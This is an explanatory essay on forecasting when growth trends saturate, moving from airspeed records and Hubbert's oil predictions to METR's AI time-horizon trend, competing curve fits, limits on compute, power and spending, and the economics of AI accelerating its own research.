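where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, T is about 217 kelvin, or −56 °C. At an airliner's 0.85 times the speed of sound, the formula gives −25 °C. At 3.2 times, it gives almost 390 °C, before the engine has burned any fuel. Aluminium loses much of its strength well below that temperature, and the engine's compressor has to take in air that is already hot.

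The American SR-71 spy plane set the present airspeed record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976. If the record had kept growing at its 1945 to 1965 rate, it would now be about 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

Engineers could have built somewhat faster aircraft. In 2004 NASA's unmanned X-43A flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds, after a rocket accelerated it. But satellites had taken over much of the SR-71's work, and airlines found that passengers preferred lower fares to faster flights. A forecaster in 1976 who knew only the physics would have had no reason to expect the SR-71's speed record to last fifty years.

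### Hubbert's oil forecast

Marion King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, made a forecast that people cite as both a triumph and a failure. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, began by noting that American oil output had grown by 7.9% a year from 1880 to 1930, and that half of all the oil the country had ever produced came from the previous 16 years. On a graph of yearly output, the area under the curve is the total produced, which can't exceed the amount of recoverable oil. Output also has to start at zero and return to zero. Hubbert drew curves by hand that met these conditions.

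Hubbert took the total from geological estimates, not from the shape of the production curve. His main figure was 150 billion barrels. A symmetrical curve peaks when half the oil has been produced, in this case 75 billion barrels. Americans had already produced almost 53 billion, and at roughly 2.5 billion a year they would reach 75 billion in nine more years, which gives a peak in 1965. In case his figure was far too low, he also drew a curve for 200 billion barrels, a third more, and it peaked only five years later, in about 1970.

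American oil output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and fell to 1.8 billion by 2008 (Deming 2023, *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*). The peak came in the year given by Hubbert's more generous alternative estimate, not his main one. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* calls the forecast prescient and notes that it brought him into conflict with the US Geological Survey.

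Oil companies then learned to extract oil from shale by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock. Output passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than 13 times what Hubbert had predicted for that year in his main curve. By 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels in all, well above even his larger estimate of what it would ever produce.

His forecast for the world did worse. Assuming a total of 1,250 billion barrels, he expected output to peak in about 2000 at two and a half times its mid-1950s level. Output in 2000 was more than four times that level, and it has since risen by roughly another fifth. Sandberg and colleagues collected many later predictions of an imminent world peak, and these have also failed fairly consistently so far.

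Deming attacks Hubbert's politics as well as his method, and concludes that the method never had any predictive value. His best argument comes from Hubbert's own paper, which describes how oil output in Illinois peaked twice. Prospectors there first found the fields they could detect from surface rocks, and output then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 they began to use seismographs, and by 1940 output reached a second peak about four times as high as the first. Hubbert knew that output could have several peaks, yet he drew a curve with only one for the whole country.

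Deming's verdict is too harsh. In 1956 Hubbert predicted a decline in US oil production that began 14 years later and lasted 38 years. He was right about the oil that companies could extract with the methods of his time, but he mistakenly treated that amount as the most that any later method could extract.

### Successive S-curves

The total amount of oil ever extracted in Illinois flattened after production first peaked, then climbed again, so it followed two successive S-curves. The same can happen when one technology replaces another. Suppose the first technology can reach a performance of 100, the second 1,000 and the third 10,000, and a new one takes over every twenty years. Although each technology levels off, the best available performance rises tenfold every twenty years, an average of about 12% a year, and over a long period this looks like a single exponential.

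Engineers can often test the claim that a particular technology is near its limit. To conclude that progress overall is near its limit, they also have to show that no other method will take over soon. An engineer in 1939 could have said correctly that propeller aircraft were almost as fast as they would ever be. She would have been wrong to conclude the same about aircraft in general, because jets later flew nearly five times as fast.

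Between November 2004 and November 2024, the clock speed of the fastest desktop processors rose by only about 60%, while the calculations per second of the world's fastest supercomputer increased about 25,000-fold. Engineers made up for the slow growth in clock speed by using smaller transistors and running far more processors in parallel. Programs that have to work through one step after another gained much less from this than programs that can be divided into parts.

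But a successor doesn't always arrive. Nothing has replaced the SR-71, because nobody wanted to pay for the faster designs that engineers knew of. A successor can also arrive too late to affect a forecast. American oil output took 48 years to pass its 1970 record, so someone making a ten-year forecast in 1970 would have been right to ignore shale.

People tend to forget technologies that stalled early, so it is hard to estimate how often successors arrive in time. A forecaster who predicts continued progress because "something always comes along" is relying on an unsupported assumption, as is one who assumes that nothing will. Forecasters who expect a successor should name it and say how far along it is.

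### Did the better forecasters know the limiting cause?

Astral Codex Ten suggests that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. For example, an engineer could have calculated a ramjet's top speed, and an economist could have foreseen that no country would pay for the next engine. This is plausible, but the example is hypothetical, and the real forecasts only partly support the suggestion.

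Hubbert's forecast of American oil production is the best evidence here, and it suggests that predictions of saturation are more reliable when the forecaster understands what drives or limits growth. Hubbert knew what would limit output and had an independent estimate of how much oil could be recovered. The IEA's solar forecasts show what happens without that understanding, if Koomey is right that the agency treated policy as the main cause of solar growth and neglected falling costs.

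But Hubbert understood the world's oil in principle as well as he understood US oil, and he used the same method for both in the same paper. His data on how much oil the world had were much poorer. An estimate from a few years earlier put the Middle East's oil at 155 billion barrels. By 1956 companies had already proved more than that, so Hubbert raised the estimate to 375 billion and called that a rough order of magnitude. The chip industry also knew what threatened clock speeds, but misjudged whether it could find a way around the problem.

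Pearl and Reed forecast the US population well for forty years using little more than census counts, though they didn't foresee the baby boom. Their success shows that a forecaster can sometimes predict growth without knowing what is slowing it, if it has already been slowing for a long time and conditions stay similar.

Knowing the cause of saturation therefore seems most useful when the forecaster can measure the limit and has reason to think it won't change before the forecast's date. Hubbert met both conditions for the United States up to 1970. He correctly judged that better methods of recovering oil would take effect too slowly to change the date of the peak within 10 or 15 years. He had no similar basis for forecasting as far ahead as 2019.

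### Why these cases give no failure rate

People collected most of these cases to make a point, so counting the correct and failed predictions among them would show only which examples writers found useful. Scott Alexander chose birth rates and solar power to criticize people who expect every trend to level off, and Deming wrote about Hubbert to discredit him. People who expect a slowdown often cite clock speeds and airspeed.

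Forecasts that came true without surprising anyone are especially easy to miss. Manufacturers who expected refrigerator sales to slow once nearly every household had one were right, but their forecasts are rarely discussed. Predictions of endless growth are just as hard to count, because many investors who believed them never wrote down a number or date.

The LUT researchers come closer to a fair sample, since they examined all of the IEA's Outlooks over thirty years instead of picking the worst. They report in pv magazine that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its solar projections were far too low. Their sample still covers only one forecaster. Unearthed counts at least 15 consecutive Outlooks that projected no growth in the yearly market for key renewable technologies, but the agency reused much the same assumptions each time, so these are closer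 to one mistake than to 15 independent ones.

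## S-curves fitted to AI progress

The most widely discussed growth curve in AI comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's capability by its time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to at least sixteen hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and METR describes the growth as exponential. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed.

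### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's current test has 228 tasks that a program can mark as solved or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says there are typically about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

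Each AI system then tries each task about six times, and METR fits this formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, a reflects its ability, and b sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. With a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, that is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. When p is 0.8, the left side is 1.39 and the horizon falls to 26 minutes. In August 2025, METR published similar horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, of 137 and 25 minutes.

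This formula is also an S-curve, but it describes how one system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It gives no evidence about whether progress will level off over the years.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works, since AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it can do. A system with that horizon has about an even chance of success on two-hour tasks overall, but not on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen.

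### Doubling times

METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, which gives an exponential trend and its doubling time. In March 2025, METR reported a doubling time of about seven months. When METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with more tasks, the doubling time depended heavily on the year in which the fitted data began.

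| Systems included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' time horizons by up to 20%. The fastest of these growth rates was therefore probably somewhat too high. By November, the usual estimate was that horizons doubled about every four months, or grew eightfold a year.

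The doubling time is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor raises the whole line on the chart without changing its slope.

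An error that affects only the longest horizons would change the slope. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the horizons of the leading systems by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, so at the recent pace it would set the trend back by about two months.

### An S-curve with its inflection point in the past

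*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a single logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. METR had reported that a logistic fit to its earlier data put the inflection point far in the future.

They also fitted a curve with two parts. Their explanation of recent progress is that developers first improved "base" systems by using more data and larger models, until this became too expensive. From September 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview, developers also trained systems to reason at length before they answer. The formula multiplies the two sources of progress:

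horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, but reasoning counts as zero for systems that don't use it. The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Unless developers find another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon then levels off.

Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a product of n equally steep logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Before the first inflection point, the product stays within a factor of five of an exponential. After the last, it is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple as it levels off. They describe progress between these two points as continuing exponentially until the last curve flattens.

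Their formula for the middle period implies a more gradual change. If the inflection points are a distance s apart, the product at time x is roughly

exp(−(s/2) × (n − x/s)²)

and its relative growth rate is n − x/s, which falls steadily to zero. With three curves, growth is at three times the rate of a single curve at the start, then at about twice, then at about the same rate. A doubling time of four months would lengthen to six and then to twelve. On a noisy chart this could easily pass for a straight line for a while, but a careful forecaster would see growth slowing before the last curve flattened.

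METR's doubling times have become shorter since 2019. This does not fit the theorem's simplified case, but it can fit the two-part curve, in which reasoning adds nothing until late 2024 and then speeds up growth. The data provide little evidence of how much each part contributes to that growth, because nearly all the leading systems after the base curve's supposed inflection point use reasoning, so their time horizons reflect only the product of the two curves.

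Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible. But in their conclusion they argue that the increase "is not exponential" and may be levelling off or linear, which is harder to reconcile with that modest aim.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

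The single S-curve fits METR's data much better than METR's exponential does, judging by the mean squared errors that Ge and colleagues report. The square roots of these give each curve's typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part S-curve | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part curve made of flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
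| Two-part curve made of exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The last row suggests that the comparison is flawed. A two-part exponential can match a plain exponential by giving reasoning almost no weight, so it should fit at least as well as METR's. It does worse because Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part curves to the systems' successes and failures on individual tasks, then judged them by their errors in minutes. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. Only the single S-curve was fitted to minimize errors in minutes, and it came first. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and that their curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

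An error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons. Suppose a curve puts every system's horizon at twice its measured value:

| System | Measured horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.001 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 16 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 18,769 | 1 |

A curve fitted to horizons measured in minutes can therefore miss the early systems badly while adding almost nothing to its total error. The ceiling of the single S-curve can be estimated from METR's figures at the time, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported on LessWrong. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had 110. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the curve's midpoint. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, here about 206 minutes, or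 just under three and a half hours.

METR measured a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last system in the data. A logistic curve that passes through this value, with the same ceiling and inflection point, gives about 20 seconds for GPT-4, whereas METR measured 4 minutes. It gives less than a thousandth of a second for GPT-2. The GPT-4 value is too low by a factor of 12, but this adds no more to the squared error than a 3% error for GPT-5 would.

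Fitting the curve to horizons in minutes, rather than to their logarithms, is defensible. A forecaster may care more about whether AI can do a day's work than about whether GPT-2's horizon was two seconds or four, and recent systems are probably a better guide to the next ones. But the longest horizons are also the least certain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. Because errors in these measurements grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, a fit in minutes gives the most weight to the noisiest data. Errors of this kind are the usual reason for working with logarithms.

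The bend in the S-curve also depends on very few systems. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out fifteen weeks after GPT-5. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, its horizon would have been about 190 minutes instead of 162, a small shortfall given how uncertain these measurements are.

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve. First, it has seen no slowdown in the growth of the horizon, but early logistic growth would show none either. Second, a ceiling fitted to early data is unreliable. This objection applies equally to METR's own distant inflection point and to the one that Ge and colleagues place in the past.

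### What later systems showed

Later measurements refute the single S-curve. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. Both are far above three and a half hours.

Part of the difference arises because METR changed its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. If the S-curve's ceiling rises in the same proportion, it becomes 5.4 hours. The range for Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, so that measurement alone would not quite establish that the adjusted ceiling had been passed. The figure for Mythos Preview is about three times that ceiling.

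These two systems don't show whether the two-part curve or METR's exponential predicts better, because the two curves gave similar forecasts until about 3 July 2026. Both forecasts were too low by about the same amount. After the same adjustment for the new tasks, a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 onwards gives horizons of roughly 6.5 hours for February 2026 and 8 hours for the end of March, about half as long as the measured horizons.

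Horizons from the second half of 2026 are a better test. The reasoning part of the formula can at most double after its inflection point in June 2026. If the base part is nearly flat by then, the whole horizon can at most roughly double. An exponential at the recent pace would double the horizon in four months and multiply it by eight in a year.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, but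 it is not yet strong, because only about one doubling time had passed since July and the two-part curve allows for nearly one doubling over that time.

The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on such work could follow a different curve from progress in programming.

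### Growth faster than an exponential

Some forecasters think that METR's exponential is too slow. They expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, as in Roodman's model of the world economy, and fit a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a date T:

horizon = A / (T − t)^q

METR tested a hyperbola in its 2025 paper and found that an exponential fitted much better.

After the release of GPT-5, a forum contributor claimed that a hyperbola now fitted METR's time-horizon data better than an exponential. He had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors on the horizons. When another contributor fitted both curves to the horizons, the exponential's error fell from six times the hyperbola's to about half of it. The exponential also did better when both were fitted to logarithms, and the first contributor accepted the correction.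 A few months later, Ge and colleagues compared their S-curve with METR's exponential in much the same way and reached the opposite conclusion to his original one about where AI was heading.

Growth sped up around 2024. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train systems by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems. The acceleration supports Ge and colleagues' idea that reasoning was a second source of progress. It doesn't show that this source is running out, and a single change of pace is poor evidence that doubling times will keep shrinking.

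The *AI 2027* scenario, a faster-than-exponential forecast from 2025, has done badly so far. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in the scenario, by late 2026 AI systems can do software tasks that take people months. He quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest systems could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, or about a working week.

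### How the scale shapes the curve

The same progress can look like an S-curve, an exponential or a straight line, depending on the scale. Suppose a system's ability improves steadily, so that each year its time horizon grows eightfold, its odds of correctly answering a question on a certain test grow about sevenfold, and its score on an index rises by 15 points. Plotted over time, the time horizon is an exponential, the share of questions answered correctly is an S-curve, and the index is a straight line.

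| Year | Score on the test | Time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4 minutes | 120 |
| 1 | 12% | 32 minutes | 135 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 hours | 150 |
| 3 | 88% | 34 hours | 165 |
| 4 | 98% | 11 days | 180 |

The test score has its inflection point in year 2 and is almost flat by year 4, although ability improved by the same amount every year. Any score out of 100% has to level off like this if systems keep improving, because the test has a maximum score.

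Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, went through most of this curve in fourteen months. When the set appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI system had solved. The next system can't score noticeably higher, however much better it is at mathematics. An S-curve would fit these scores very well, but it wouldn't show when AI's mathematical ability will stop improving.

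METR designed the time horizon partly to avoid a ceiling on scores, since tasks can always be made longer. In practice, METR runs out of long tasks. Until the November update, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once a system solves nearly all the tasks, METR can no longer measure the task length at which it would fail half the time, and the estimate depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the data. A forecaster who plots every system with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" at exactly 16 will see a false plateau.

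Even within the range of the test, the difficulty added by a tenfold increase in task length varies. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the task took people. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equal in difficulty. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

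Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They calculated each system's ability directly from its results, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. Their finding matters more for extrapolation, because nobody knows whether month-long tasks are much harder for AI than week-long ones or only longer. If the two are nearly equal in difficulty, a small improvement could make the horizon jump from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while systems improve as fast as before, and the chart would show an S-curve.

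The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI progress in points rather than units of time, but a point has no everyday meaning. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests and estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the systems together, so harder tests can measure progress once systems reach the limit of easier ones. According to Epoch AI's pages on the index, the leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or by about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year, so progress on this scale has been close to a straight line.

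A straight line on the index is compatible with the exponential growth in METR's time horizons. Naam notes that, among the systems METR has measured, a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fifteen points a year, the time horizon would double about three times a year, or once every four months.

Progress at a single company can be less steady. METR investigated Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and found that scores on the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8) (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Naam attributes much of this acceleration to Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would not make the leading score rise faster. METR thinks that by October 2026 most of the acceleration came from AI's help with research.

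None of these scales measures ordinary work. Naam collected figures from inside Google and OpenAI on how long a task can be before their systems succeed less than 80% of the time. He puts this limit at about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The OpenAI figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

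Real tasks are messier than METR's, and nobody has checked in advance that they can be done. But researchers also choose which tasks to give an AI system. If they give a better system harder tasks of the same length, its success rate at that length may hardly change, and its measured horizon would then level off even though it was doing harder work.

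## Estimating when AI growth will slow

Forecasters can't tell from AI's past progress where it will level off, so some use methods other than fitting an S-curve. One is to estimate when the things AI companies need more of each year, such as money and electricity, will run short. Another is to base the estimate only on how long the growth has lasted so far.

### What AI growth uses up

| Input | Recent growth | Nearest limit |
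|---|---|---|
| Money | Four large firms plan to invest 77% more in 2026 than in 2025 | Their income, and what investors will lend them |
| Chips | AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | Chip factories, which take years to build |
| Electricity | AI's use more than doubles each year | Power stations and connections to the grid |
| Text for training | The largest training sets have grown three- to fourfold a year | The amount of text that people have published |
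| Researchers | Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025 | The number of people with the right skills |

The figures for chips and staff are estimates by Epoch AI and others, collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI speeds up its own development. The paper also cites an estimate that the computing used to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though the paper has little data from after 2024.

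These rates can't all continue. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year and the world's stock of AI computing grows 3.3-fold, the run's share of that stock rises by 36% a year. For a while, companies can get the chips by taking them from other work. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, but it needs experiments to find better methods.

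According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because factories already made close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. If AI chips make up 5% of a factory's output, their production can grow twentyfold before anyone has to build another factory. After that, the supply of AI computing can grow only as fast as the industry adds factories or improves its chips.

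Epoch AI estimates that chips do about 40% more calculations per unit of electricity each year. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, AI's power demand grows about 2.4-fold a year. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put that demand in the United States at about 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. At 2.4-fold annual growth, it would match the entire country's average consumption, about 480 gigawatts, around the end of 2030. The report projected around 50 gigawatts for 2030, or growth of only 58% a year.

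Text may run out sooner. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of usable human writing contains about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, equal to about an eighth of that estimate.

An online essay from about 2023, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, argued that for such reasons AI would soon level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humans know. Developers have since found that problems whose answers a computer can check are a partial substitute for text, since they can produce more of them as needed. This helps less in subjects where checking an answer requires an expert or a laboratory.

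### A bound on spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. After their first-quarter results they planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. That is a rise of 77%. The output of the whole US economy was about $31 trillion in 2025. If the firms' spending keeps rising by 77% a year, the time until it equals that output is

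log(31 / 0.725) / log(1.77) = 6.6 years.

The growth rate therefore has to fall before 2033. Even if US output grew by 10% a year, far faster than usual, this deadline would be only about 16 months later.

A nearer limit is the firms' own revenue, which came to about $1.6 trillion in 2025. If their investment kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Even if revenue grew by 15% a year, investment would exceed it by 2029. The firms could borrow for a time, but lenders would have to believe that AI will earn enough to repay them.

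The bound applies only to the growth rate of spending. Investment could grow by 77% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 10% a year after that, and AI companies would still have more computing power every year.

### How much would slower inputs slow AI?

A model gains about the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time its training computing doubles. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies about 4.5 points per doubling. A better algorithm that halves the computing needed for the same result has the same effect as doubling the computing, so it also adds about 4.5 points.

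If training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, 10 from compute and 7 from algorithms. This is slightly faster than its recent rise. If compute growth slows, the effect on the index depends on how fast algorithms improve.

| Yearly growth in training computing | Points a year if algorithms improve as before | Points a year if algorithms slow in proportion |
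|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 17 | 17 |
| 2-fold | 12 | 8 |
| None | 7 | 0 |

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker defended the view in the right-hand column. They argued that better algorithms come from spending on computing, so METR's time horizons should grow in proportion to the growth in computing. In one of their projections, which uses OpenAI's plans for computing, AI reaches month-long tasks seven years later than it would if the simple trend continued.

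Hans Gundlach found that most gains from better algorithms appear only in very large models, which supports this view. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may instead be because researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models, expecting to have more computing every year. If computing stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms, but nobody knows how much they would find.

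### Toby Ord's case for slowing from 2027

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His essays suggest why. Since late 2024, AI companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They have also let models reason for longer before answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts that a company needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model reason 100 times as long.

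Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their costs. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model to predict text and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from $101 million to $110 million. Once reinforcement learning also costs $100 million, the next tenfold increase raises the total from $200 million to $1.1 billion. Having the model reason for longer avoids that training expense but adds to the cost of every answer.

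One reply is that the price of AI is falling. If it falls tenfold each year, an answer that takes 100 times as much reasoning will cost in two years what an ordinary answer costs now. Companies may also find cheaper ways to train models. After its investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026, METR reported no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data over the following 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR added that it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

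Ord's forecast starts in 2027, so rapid progress in 2026 doesn't refute it, and some of that progress may be hard to repeat. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos Preview's strength may come from an unusually large increase in training computing that Anthropic can't sustain. Ord's argument is strongest if companies keep using today's methods, and applies less if they or their AI systems find better ones.

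### When AI does AI research

Past technologies are a poor guide to a technology that does research on itself. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design new ones, but people came up with the ideas. AI systems now write most of the code at some AI companies and run some of the experiments.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that if a machine were cleverer than every human, it could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues show why this might not happen. Better AI produces more research, but the easiest improvements come first, so each further one takes more work. Whether growth speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

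Suppose a company's staff and computing stay fixed, and the efficiency of its algorithms takes 12 months to double the first time. The table shows how long each later doubling takes, depending on how each doubling changes the growth rate.

| Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Months for successive doublings |
|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.5 | 12, 8, 5.3, 3.6 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
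| Multiplies it by 0.75 | 12, 16, 21, 28 |

In the top row, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into three years, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the growth. In the bottom row, growth fades even though AI is helping with the research. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have followed the bottom row's pattern, needing ever more research to keep growing at the same rate. However, those industries' products did not do the research themselves, as AI could.

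They call growth like that in the top row self-sustaining acceleration. To estimate how close AI is to it, they consider how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the Epoch index. The threshold is about 15% more research per point. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points, which at the threshold yields about 1% more research (0.065 × 15%). In their model, that eventually produces another 1% gain in efficiency, so the feedback just sustains itself.

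Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that they get four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have meant about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

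Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with only 1.7 times on Cunningham and colleagues' central figures. Much of this gap could come from how far one trusts what the engineers say about their productivity. If AI actually made them 1.5 times as productive, the gain was 2.6% per point and the feedback would have to be nearly six times as strong.

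A better measure of productivity would therefore help settle the question, but researchers don't agree on one. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from this figure and concluded that AI had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

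### Why the feedback may fade

Self-sustaining growth can end if AI improves only part of a process. If training a model takes two 50-hour steps, making one of them a thousand times as fast still leaves just over 50 hours. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Companies can also speed up research for a while by giving AI more of their computing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI systems writing code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it is now 10%, it can grow only another tenfold, which would leave no research computing for experiments.

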